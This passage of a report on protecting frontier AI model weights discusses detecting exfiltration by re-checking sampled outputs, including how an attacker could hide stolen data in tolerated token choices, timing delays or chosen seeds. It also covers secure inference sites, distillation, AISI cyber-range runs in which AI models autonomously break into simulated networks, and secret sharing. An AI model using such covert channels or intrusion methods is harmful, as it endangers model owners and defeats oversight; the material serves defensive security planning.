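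GPUs round numbers as they add them, and the order in which they add them varies with the load, so an honest server sometimes picks a different token from the one the verifier expects. The verifier has to accept these small differences, and an attacker can hide stolen data in them.

However, the verifier's rules limit how much the attacker can hide. If the verifier would accept any of four tokens at some position, the attacker's choice among them carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and if it would accept only one, the choice carries nothing. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions left any choice. If each of those positions allows two tokens, the attacker can hide roughly 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token, assuming that the receiver doesn't have the seed and that the attacker has limited ability to search for favourable answers. A free choice from the whole vocabulary would give about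 16 bits per token.

### What the experiment found

Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four openly available models. Two were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two were Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion. The researchers then counted the bits an attacker could have sent at each position without triggering the strictest alarm.

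For the 30-billion-parameter model, the attacker could use less than 0.5% of the capacity, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a 1 TB model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Longer questions, of up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the protection only slightly.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of less than 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The intended figure is probably 0.01%, because the axes of the plots are in per cent. The difference is large because the rate applies to each token. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% would wrongly flag at least one token in 99% of honest 500-token answers, compared with about 5% of them at a rate of 0.01%.

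The assumed traffic figure is also inconsistent. It is "1000Gb" a day in the text, which would normally mean 1,000 gigabits, or 125 gigabytes, but 1 TB a day in one of the plots. At the lower rate, a terabyte would take eight days to leave without the check and at least 1,600 days with it. Only the higher rate fits the claim of "about one day". The slowdown is 200-fold at either rate.

That slowdown is relative to an attacker who can fill all the outgoing traffic with stolen data. An attacker who had to make each answer read like normal text would already be slower, so the check would slow them by less than a factor of 200. But the 0.5% is an upper limit, and a real attacker would probably achieve much less.

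The larger uncertainty is whether the limit would stay as low in a real service. Rinberg and colleagues calculated it from honest answers to ordinary questions, not from a staged attack, and an attacker might find questions that leave far more positions open. They also asked OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. Its answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on the researchers' own machine. A commercial service may therefore give an attacker more room than a laboratory does. Many services also speed up their models by letting a smaller model draft the text, and some versions of this method make several tokens acceptable where otherwise only one would be.

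### What the verifier depends on

The verification server adds a separate layer of defence only if the attacker can't compromise it along with the server it checks. Both need a copy of the model and similar software, so the same attack could easily work on both. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier on separate hardware and software, inside a trusted execution environment, or with a version of the code from before the break-in. The verifier can be slow, so its software can be simple and its network connection can have very little bandwidth. It could send out only its verdicts, which matters because it also holds the weights.

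The log must be complete, because a server that can send an unrecorded message avoids the check. The attacker must also be unable to predict which messages the verifier will draw, or to choose the seeds. An attacker who controlled the seeds could try one after another until the honest answer happened to contain the bits they wanted to send out, and that answer would pass the check.

This method cannot detect some leaks. The server could encode data in the delays between tokens, which neither checking the text nor counting bytes would catch. Sending replies at a steady pace reduces that risk. The method also can't help if somebody has trained the model to reveal its weights, because the trusted copy would produce the same answer.

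The check detects a theft but does not stop it unless the operator holds answers until they pass. If the verifier only samples a log, a flagged answer has already been sent. An operator could hold every answer and regenerate those that fail, but it would then have to check all the traffic and accept some delay. A compromise is to slow down any user or GPU that produces many suspicious tokens.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

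A more drastic approach is to build a site that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes such sites and aims for SL5. The design relies on strict partitions, one-way links and formally verified protocols.

Partitions divide the system into zones with few connections between them, so that a breach of one doesn't expose the rest. A one-way link, or data diode, can physically carry data in only one direction. An optical version has a light source at the sending end and only a sensor at the receiving end. If the weights enter through such a link, an attacker inside can't send them back out through it, whatever software they control.

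A site that uses data diodes still needs at least one link in each direction, because questions have to come in and answers have to go out. A diode doesn't limit how much data leaves on the outbound link, so that link still needs a cap on volume or a check on the contents. A one-way link also can't carry the acknowledgements that ordinary network software relies on, so the sender can't confirm that a message arrived.

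The protocols are the rules for messages that pass between zones. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design follows its specification for every possible input, which is stronger than testing it on some of them. It is practical only for small and simple components, so RAND wants the critical ones to be purpose-built with minimal features. A proof does not cover properties that the specification leaves out. For example, if the specification covers the contents of messages but not their timing, a verified component could still leak data through delays.

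RAND says that operators can build these sites today with proven technologies. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, but the new claim covers only sites that run trained models with fixed software, which avoid the constant changes that make research and training hard to secure. RAND also recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so its claim is that the components exist, not that anyone has tested such a site.

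Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule the design out for most commercial services. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software can also weaken security, because flaws discovered after the site opens are harder to patch. A company would probably also be reluctant to put its newest model in a building where it can't change the software every week.

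### Keys are too small to hold back

A measure that would keep an attacker from sending out the weights for most of a year can still let an encryption key out quickly, because the key is far smaller. A cap of 1 Mbit/s lets a 256-bit key through in about a quarter of a millisecond. With the verification server, if an attacker can hide 0.08 bits in each token (0.5% of 16 bits), sending the key takes 3,200 tokens, or six to seven answers of 500 tokens each.

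Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might already have taken an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup service. In that case, replacing a leaked key doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the stolen copy.

An attacker who steals an encrypted copy of the weights also needs its key. The copy is as large as the weights, so a cap on outgoing data can delay its theft. The operator has to apply the cap to backup systems as well, even though their encrypted contents may seem harmless. It also helps to encrypt the backups with a different key from the one the accelerators use, because an attacker who has broken into an accelerator may be able to read its key and would otherwise be able to decrypt the backups with it.

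### Research ideas leave in people's heads

AI companies also want to protect their algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Somebody who steals two years' worth of these insights could therefore reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

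A single idea may fit in a paragraph. It also exists in many places, including code on laptops, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of staff, and it can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor sees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts they consulted thought that recruiting or deceiving people, which limits on network traffic do not affect, was highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states.

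Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the knowledge they need. At the lower levels this resembles good industry practice. At the highest levels it involves shielded offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers need to talk to each other but don't need a copy of the weights on their laptops.

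Stealing the ideas behind a model still gives a thief less than stealing its weights, because the thief must then find the chips, data and money to train a model. A thief who has the weights can also learn some of the techniques behind them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so an attacker can use it without sending the weights out. A link capped at 1 Mbit/s can carry about 2.7 billion tokens of plain text a day. In the 93 days it would take to send a terabyte of weights, the same link could carry 250 billion tokens of answers.

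The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would have fitted through such a link. At 2 kilobytes each, its 151 million answers would total about 300 GB, an average of 0.3 Mbit/s over the three months. Longer answers would need more bandwidth, but this rate is modest for a public service. The verification server would also have passed all of the answers, because they were the outputs the model was supposed to produce.

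Rinberg and colleagues treat distillation as a separate problem with its own defences, such as limiting each user's queries and giving less detailed information about the model's probabilities. Anyone with enough accounts can easily get around per-user limits. The exchanges average about 470 per day for each of the 3,500 accounts in Anthropic's accusation, and a busy software developer's automated tools could also produce that many.

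## How long can the inner layers hold under sustained attack?

The inner layers can only delay a sufficiently capable attacker. Whether they hold long enough therefore depends on how quickly the operator notices the attack and stops it.

### Delay, detection and response

In *Time-based security explained* (1998), the security consultant Winn Schwartau built a theory of defence on this idea. Its main formula is:

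P > D + R

A barrier is good enough if it delays the attacker (P) for longer than the defender takes to detect the attack (D) and respond to it (R), or P > D + R.

Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop. The alarm reacts to a broken window within about a second. The police take 20 seconds to assess the call, 20 seconds to send a car and one to four minutes to drive there. The robbers assume that the police response takes two minutes, so if the window offers no protection, they expect to have 121 seconds to take the jewellery. A window that holds for three minutes would ruin their plan, though the police could take nearly five minutes to arrive.

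An article in Times Higher Education calls D + R the exposure time and uses it to measure a network's maximum risk. An operator can measure D and R by timing detection and response in a drill, but P depends on the attacker's skill, which the operator can only guess.

Nuclear sites use a similar model, in which sensors detect intruders, barriers delay them and guards respond. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on protecting buildings, adds up the time an intruder needs to break through each barrier and move between them. The total, counted from when a sensor first detects the intruder, should equal the guards' response time. Barriers in front of the first sensor don't count, because an undetected intruder can take as long as necessary to get through them.

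Suppose an intruder needs 5 minutes to get through a wall and another 10 to break into a vault, and the guards need 12 minutes to arrive. An alarm when the intruder starts on the wall gives the guards 15 minutes, which is enough, but an alarm when the intruder starts on the vault gives them only 10. Nuclear security engineers use the term "critical detection point" for the last point at which an alarm still gives guards enough time. Adding sensors beyond that point doesn't help the guards arrive before the intruder gets into the vault.

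For the Red Zone, Thiergart and colleagues adopt the response times in US rules for secret material. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the material is in open storage, and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers while the room is empty. A running server with readable weights in its memory seems closer to open storage. Guards who arrive within 5 minutes could interrupt an attack like TEE.fail, which takes about 15 minutes, but guards who need 15 might be too late. Both limits run from the alarm, which a dishonest technician with permission to enter may not trigger.

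### When 30 hours is enough

Suppose the inner layers of a weight enclave delay an attacker for 30 hours, and the operator needs 20 hours to notice the attack and 6 to cut it off.

| Situation | Delay | Detection plus response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 30 hours | 20 + 6 = 26 hours | The operator stops the attack with 4 hours to spare |
| The attacker works twice as fast | 15 hours | 26 hours | The response comes 11 hours too late |
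| The outer sensors are gone, and detection takes twice as long | 30 hours | 40 + 6 = 46 hours | The response comes 16 hours too late |
| Both | 15 hours | 46 hours | The response comes 31 hours too late |

The inner barriers are just as strong in the third row as in the first, but they no longer protect the weights because the outer layers, now lost, also provided the warning. Thiergart and colleagues describe fences and building controls as layers that make it more likely that someone will notice an intruder before the Red Zone. An operator who plans to survive the loss of those layers therefore needs sensors inside the enclave that can report an alarm without the outer network.

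The margin in the first row is also small, because an attacker who works just over 15% faster than expected uses up all of it. The 20-hour detection time can only be an average. If the operator is equally likely to notice the attack in any given hour, detection takes more than 24 hours in e^(−24/20), or about 30%, of attacks, and each of those attacks succeeds. The failure rate is about 64% against the faster attacker and 55% without the outer sensors.

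Under the same assumptions, halving the response time to 3 hours lowers the failure rate only from 30% to 26%, while halving the average detection time lowers it to 9%. In this example, the operator should fund faster detection before faster response.

### How quickly AI can attack a network

A barrier also delays attackers for less time as they improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database.

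In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole route, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May, a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The range had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. These success rates show that AI can carry out a long attack alone, but they don't measure how many hours it saves.

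AISI later timed AI models attacking its Zero Energy range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The goal is a secret that gives administrator control of the research network. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

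A defence that needs 26 hours to detect and respond would have interrupted GPT-6 Astra's median run but not GPT-6.2 Astra's. AISI had expected the range to hold for much longer. An operator that sets a required delay when building a site could find that a single new model makes that delay too short.

These times were measured without active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" defenders, according to AISI (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Avoiding them would probably slow the attack.

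A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without any logins. The result is therefore weaker evidence about breaking into a company, but the models' starting position was closer to that of an attacker who has already got past the outer layers. A weight enclave should still be harder to attack than a small office network running Windows, since it runs only signed code and far fewer programs.

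Real intruders can also move quickly. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, cites an average of 29 minutes between an intruder first accessing a network and reaching a second machine. The fastest case took 27 seconds. At that point the intruder is still far from reading the weights, but an operator who takes 20 hours to notice the intrusion may have to search many machines.

### What active defenders change

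Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran AI attackers on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target without a defender and none against the most effective defence. In a military intelligence scenario, defence reduced the number of machines taken from all 16 to none. On a company network, the attacker still broke in, but it progressed three times more slowly and compromised 45% fewer machines.

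A threefold slowdown would turn 15 hours of delay into 45, more than enough in the worked example. However, the tests on the 6- and 30-machine networks lasted only 60 minutes, so complete prevention there means the defence held for an hour. The defending agents also had a lot of access, and in one arrangement a single agent could administer every machine. An attacker who took over that agent would control the whole network. Several members of the team work for a company that supplied some of the ranges, and others work for a robotics security firm.

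Fast detection alone did not stop the attacker. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did and removed malicious software that the leading model had left in place. But it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

Some defenders may not notice the attack. When AISI ran AI agents against a copy of its systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. According to *BlueSTAR*, companies have automated detection and simple scripted responses, but people still make the larger decisions. An operator could respond faster by making some of these decisions in advance. For example, software could cut an enclave's outgoing connection as soon as an alarm goes off. A false alarm would only interrupt work until somebody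 restored the connection.

### A hundred attempts

A state that badly wants the weights will try again if its first attempt fails. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. To keep that chance below 10% over 100 attempts, the operator would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.1%.

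The formula exaggerates the danger if the attacker repeats the same attack. If there is a 1% chance that a device has a certain flaw, an attacker who tries to exploit that flaw 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. An attempt adds to the risk when it involves something new, such as a different employee or a recently discovered software flaw.

AI makes new attempts cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The latter two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. Neither solved the range, but they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168.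 At that price, the attacker in the SL5 draft could buy almost six million runs with its $1 billion budget.

Being caught limits an attacker much more than cost does. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker noticed and permanently shut out. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is only 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9%. If half of all failures lead to a permanent lockout, the chance falls to about 2%. Lockouts help less against a state, which can usually come back with another stolen identity or through another supplier, but returning still takes time, and the lost access may be hard to replace.

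### Tired staff and late patches

The chance of success per attempt also changes during a long campaign, as attackers learn which alarms are slow and which employees reply to unexpected messages. If the chance starts at 1% and each attempt is 2% more likely to succeed than the last, the hundredth attempt has about a 7% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds is then about 96%, compared with 63% if each attempt's chance stayed at 1%.

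Defenders get tired during a sustained attack. Schneier on Security's *The Speed of Security* (2003) argues that security needs round-the-clock monitoring, so companies have to find a cheap and effective way to do it. The article is responding to a report by the analyst firm Gartner, which gave the burden of such monitoring as a reason not to install intrusion detection. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. The SL5 draft's rule that two authorised people must always be present in the Red Zone doubles this to 8.4 people, all of whom need the highest clearance. An attacker can wear defenders out with false alarms until they begin to dismiss alerts without checking them.

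Weight enclaves are also hard to patch quickly, because all their software has to pass tests and be signed first. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An operator who skips the tests to meet that deadline might install faulty or malicious code, but waiting for them leaves a known flaw open. Engineers busy with an attack are also likely to postpone any patch that requires restarting the servers.

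Emergency exceptions cause similar trouble. During an outage, an engineer may open a temporary connection or give a contractor an extra login, and then forget to remove it. An attacker who can cause outages can therefore lead engineers to create these exceptions. The operator can make every exception expire automatically after a few hours, so anyone who still needs one has to ask again.

Repair reduces the risk from repeated attempts. If each failed attempt leads to a fix that makes the next one 2% less likely to succeed, the total risk after 100 attempts is about 35% instead of 63%. It never rises above about 39%, however many times the attacker tries. This requires the operator to notice the failed attempts and find out how they worked.

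Regularly replacing passwords and keys also keeps an attacker from collecting them one at a time. Suppose a theft requires three passwords, and the attacker has a 20% chance of stealing each one in a given week. If the operator never changes them, the attacker will almost certainly have all three within a year. If the operator changes them every week, the attacker has to steal all three in the same week. The chance of that is 0.8% in any one week and about 34% over a year. Refreshing the shares of a split key works the same way. The commentary on two-person rules in the SL5 draft suggests rotating people as well, so that the same two don't have long enough to plan a theft together.

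### Can anyone protect weights for two years?

Some supporters of SL5 think it should give an 80–90% chance of keeping the weights safe for two years from a leading state's top-priority effort to steal them. The monthly risk of theft would have to stay below about 0.9% for an 80% chance, or about 0.4% for a 90% chance. Nobody can measure a risk that small in advance, so people on both sides of the dispute over whether SL5 can achieve this rely mostly on judgement.

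Sceptics think no one can protect a file for that long while it is in use. They say RAND's measures would not be enough and don't cover some standard espionage techniques. They also doubt that any company would adopt the measures in full, especially the isolation and supply-chain rules. In their experience, an organisation that finds a requirement too painful tends to substitute something weaker and call it equivalent. Some would therefore rather prepare for the consequences of a theft, though they don't expect companies to do much of that either.

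Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* sets out how the US could build such protection through a national programme. Nevo helped introduce the security levels in RAND's 2024 report, so this is not an independent assessment. The plan starts with small sites that only run finished models, followed by full-scale government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. US intelligence and military agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins, and operators would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

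Under Nevo's plan, the government would pay for much of the work, which partly answers the objection that companies won't adopt the measures. But Nevo concedes that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against this kind of attacker. Competition also discourages any one company from spending heavily on security. Quarterly tests would find some flaws before an attacker did, but a state could try something new every day between tests.

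The sceptics seem to be right about the models that companies serve to the public today, which lack most of the protections that SL5 would require. Their case is weaker against a purpose-built site that runs one finished model, because nobody has publicly tested one. RAND claims only that SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations, and does not guarantee that it would hold for two years.

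A defence that fails after one year may still be worth building. If open-weight models continue to match closed ones after four to seven months, and do so in areas other than hacking, year-old weights will give a thief little that isn't freely available. But the company would have to protect its newest model throughout that year, and a state that stole a model able to automate AI research might benefit within weeks.

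## How should keys, copies and sites be duplicated?

An AI company that keeps its weights at only one site can lose them in a fire. A copy at a second site protects against the fire but gives a thief another place to try. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each site, the second copy raises the risk of theft from 5% to nearly 10%.

The company can avoid most of this conflict for stored copies by keeping encrypted copies of the weights in several places and splitting the key so that no single site can decrypt them. Copies that serve users are harder to protect, because a server has to hold the weights in readable form while it runs the model.

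Besides reducing the risk of theft, limiting the number of copies makes inspection easier. An inspector checking how a company uses a model must be able to monitor every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in a few physical locations, such as the data centre where the model was trained and perhaps some others.

An encrypted copy is much less of a liability than a readable one. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a design for encrypted model files, assumes that the attacker has the whole file and can examine it with any available tool. Without the key, recovering the weights should be computationally infeasible. The design also assumes a trustworthy key service and does not cover how to protect it. With encrypted files, the company has to duplicate a 32-byte key safely instead of terabytes of weights.

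### Splitting a key among several holders

According to Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the most secure arrangement keeps a cryptographic key in one well-guarded place, but a breakdown, a sudden death or sabotage could then make it inaccessible. Extra copies solve that problem but create more opportunities for intrusion, betrayal and mistakes.

Shamir begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. There are 462 possible groups of five, and each group needs a separate lock that none of its members can open but each of the other six scientists can.

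His solution is a threshold scheme, which splits a secret into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing. It relies on the number of points needed to determine a curve. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. Similarly, it takes three points to determine a curve of the form D + ax + bx².

Suppose the secret D is 12, and five sites should each hold a share, with any three able to rebuild it. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, so 20 becomes 3. The company picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, which gives the curve

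q(x) = 12 + 5x + 3x²

Site 1 receives q(1) = 20, which becomes 3. The other four sites receive 0, 3, 12 and 10. The company then erases the curve. If sites 1, 2 and 3 later combine their shares, they can calculate the secret:

D = 3 × q(1) − 3 × q(2) + q(3) = 9 − 0 + 3 = 12

An attacker who has stolen the shares at sites 1 and 2 knows only that the secret equals 9 plus the third share. That share could be any of 17 numbers, all equally likely, and each gives a different secret. The attacker has therefore learned nothing about the secret, and a faster computer would not help. A real system works the same way but replaces 17 with a prime larger than any possible key.

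Each share is about as large as the secret, so five shares of a 32-byte key take up roughly 160 bytes. A company could split the weights the same way, which would protect them even if somebody broke the encryption. However, five shares of a 1-terabyte model would take up 5 terabytes, and rebuilding the model would require gathering three of them. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key is much easier, although the weights' secrecy then also depends on the encryption.

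### Five sites with different thresholds

Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of five sites, and that each site has a 10% chance of being destroyed. If every site holds a full copy of the key, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, but the chance that the company loses all five is only 0.001%.

With a 3-of-5 split, the attacker has to compromise at least three sites. There are ten ways to choose three sites out of five, and five ways to choose four, so the chance is

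10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The company loses the key if at least three shares are destroyed, and the same calculation with 10% gives 0.86%.

| Shares needed to rebuild the key | Chance that an attacker gets the key | Chance that the company loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a full copy at each site) | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
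| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A key kept at a single site would leak 5% of the time and be lost 10% of the time, so the 3-of-5 split makes both less likely.

The best threshold depends on how much worse a leak is than a loss. Raising it from two to three is worthwhile even if a leak is only 0.4 times as bad as a loss. Raising it from three to four is worthwhile only if a leak is about 65 times as bad, because it adds a little secrecy but a large risk of losing the key. A leak of frontier weights might be that much worse, since the company can train another model but cannot take back a stolen one. Losing the key is also less serious while the model is still running somewhere, because the company can encrypt those weights again with a new key.

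Shamir recommends setting n to 2k − 1, so a key that takes three shares to recover is split into five. The company can then recover the key after a disaster destroys two sites, and the key stays secret even if spies have robbed two of the remaining three. After such a disaster, though, the company needs all three surviving shares to recover the key, so it should quickly create shares for replacement sites, which it can do without changing the existing ones.

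These figures assume that the sites fail independently. A single cause that affects several sites can easily outweigh the benefit of splitting the key. If one administrator account controls all five key stores, and attackers have a 1% chance of stealing it, the risk of a leak rises from 0.12% to more than 1%. A war that reaches three of the sites in the same week can destroy the key.

Splitting the key also doesn't protect a site that has rebuilt it. Shamir's example is a machine that signs company cheques when any three executives insert their cards, and destroys its temporary copy of the signing key afterwards. An AI server can't destroy its copy of the key after every answer, because it needs the weights continuously. If all five sites serve the model, a break-in at any one of them can expose readable weights, so the 22.6% figure applies again.

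### Refreshing the shares

Shares become less safe over time because an attacker can steal one this year and another next year. If the 5% chance of compromise applies to each site each year, and the company keeps the same shares for five years, an attacker has about an 8% chance of collecting at least three.

Shamir's remedy is to change the shares without changing the secret. In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues developed this into a scheme that periodically renews the shares of sensitive, long-lived secrets.

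In the example above, the company can refresh the shares by adding a second random curve that equals zero at x = 0, such as 4x + 7x². The five shares change from 3, 0, 3, 12 and 10 to 14, 2, 10, 4 and 1. Sites 1, 2 and 3 still get 3 × 14 − 3 × 2 + 10 = 46, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17. An attacker who combines last year's share from site 1 with this year's shares from sites 2 and 3 gets 13 instead of 12. The sites can also generate the second curve jointly, so nobody has to rebuild the key to refresh the shares.

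Refreshing once a year lowers the five-year risk from 8% to about 0.6%, and refreshing every month lowers it to about 0.005%. The monthly figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that the company expels every intruder at each refresh. An intruder who is still in the site's computer can read the new share. Each refresh therefore has to include rebuilding the machines from trusted software, and the sites have to delete the old shares from their backups.

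Replacing the key every month does not protect encrypted copies that an attacker has already taken, because the old key still opens them. The company has to protect the old key for as long as the model is valuable, and destroy every share of that key once it is no longer needed.

### When a site gives false answers

A compromised site can leak its share or return a false one. If site 2 returns 1 instead of its original 0, the calculation gives 9 instead of 12, and the weights won't decrypt. If all five sites respond and only one share is false, the company can identify it because the other four fall on the same curve. If two are false, the company can try all ten groups of three shares until one produces a key that works.

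A false answer is harder to handle when machines have no way to check it. Suppose several servers keep copies of the key service's list of approved software, and engineers have just withdrawn approval for a flawed version. A malicious server could report the version as still approved to one machine and as withdrawn to another.

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease called this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982, after an imaginary army in which some generals are traitors. The classic result is that reaching agreement despite f malicious servers requires at least 3f + 1 servers in total.

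Suppose f of a system's n servers are malicious. Those f servers may never reply, so the system can't wait for more than n − f replies. But the missing servers may be honest and slow, in which case all f malicious servers are among those that did reply. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which have to outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. With three servers, one of them malicious, the system can wait for only two replies, and if they disagree it can't tell which is true. With four servers, it can wait for three replies and go with the majority.

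Five servers can tolerate only one malicious server, the same as four, because tolerating two takes at least seven. Five are slightly worse than four, because two or more of them are more likely to be malicious. If each server has a 5% chance of compromise, that probability is 1.4% with four servers and 2.3% with five. With seven servers, the chance of three or more being malicious is about 0.4%.

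A company with five sites can therefore keep a 3-of-5 key secret when two sites are compromised, but it cannot rely on the five to agree on a list. It needs seven sites to do both when two are malicious. In some systems, a trusted chip in each server prevents the server from sending contradictory messages, which lowers the requirement to 2f + 1. The company then depends on the chip, which might have the same weaknesses as the trusted execution environments that researchers have broken.

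Each site can also decide for itself whether to release its own share of the key. An attacker who wants to run a withdrawn version then has to find three sites that still accept it. This limits the damage from one malicious site, but the honest sites still need a reliable way to receive updates to the list.

### Controls in series and in parallel

Two controls are in series if an attacker has to defeat both, and in parallel if defeating either one is enough. The five-site table covers both arrangements and the range between them. Full copies of the key at every site are in parallel, so any one site can restore service or leak the key. A 5-of-5 split is in series, so recovering or stealing the key takes shares from all five sites. The thresholds in between are compromises.

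For network connections between sites, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. This requirement comes from the "Rule of Two" of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which lets government departments protect classified data with layers of commercial products. For these connections, NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* describes two nested, independent encryption tunnels. The inner device encrypts the data, and the outer device encrypts the result. An eavesdropper who exploits a flaw in the outer device sees only the encrypted output of the inner one.

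The link stops if either encryptor fails, because both block traffic when they fail. Suppose each encryptor is out of service 1% of the time and has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes its traffic.

| Arrangement | Chance that traffic is exposed | Share of time the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| One encryptor | 1% | 1% |
| Two in series | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two in parallel | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two parallel chains, each with two in series | 0.02% | 0.04% |

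The last arrangement is much better than a single encryptor on both measures, but it needs four devices. The choice of suppliers trades one measure against the other. If both chains use the same two suppliers, an eavesdropper needs flaws in both suppliers' products and has only that pair to attack, but a faulty update from either supplier could stop both chains at once. With four suppliers, one faulty update stops only one chain, but the eavesdropper has two pairs of products to attack.

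Redundancy for these encryptors is still an open question in the SL5 draft. An outage would be tolerable because the link doesn't carry complete sets of weights, though researchers at a remote office might lose a day's work. A more basic open question is whether several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance connection against the most capable states at all.

The requirement for two manufacturers may be loosening elsewhere. According to *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, a page by Curtiss-Wright, which sells such equipment, the NSA now allows one manufacturer to supply both layers if it shows that the two products have sufficiently independent code and cryptography. This makes the equipment easier to buy, but independent code does little to stop a dishonest employee who can sign updates for both products. The stricter rule in the SL5 draft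 seems justified against an attacker who can spend years placing such an employee.

The same idea works for stored data. The NSA handbook describes using two independent layers of encryption to protect data on devices that are switched off or that nobody has logged in to. An AI company could encrypt its backup weights twice and split each key among different people. Restoring a copy would then require both keys, so losing either one would make the backup unrecoverable.

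### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions, each with several availability zones that have separate buildings, power, cooling and network connections. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, this design should keep a region running when one zone fails. But an attack in March 2026 disabled more than one zone.

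Iran launched missiles and drones at several Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it. On 1 March, AWS reported that "objects" had struck one of its zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), causing sparks and a fire (404 Media, *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*). By 3 March, it had confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain (Bloomberg Law, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

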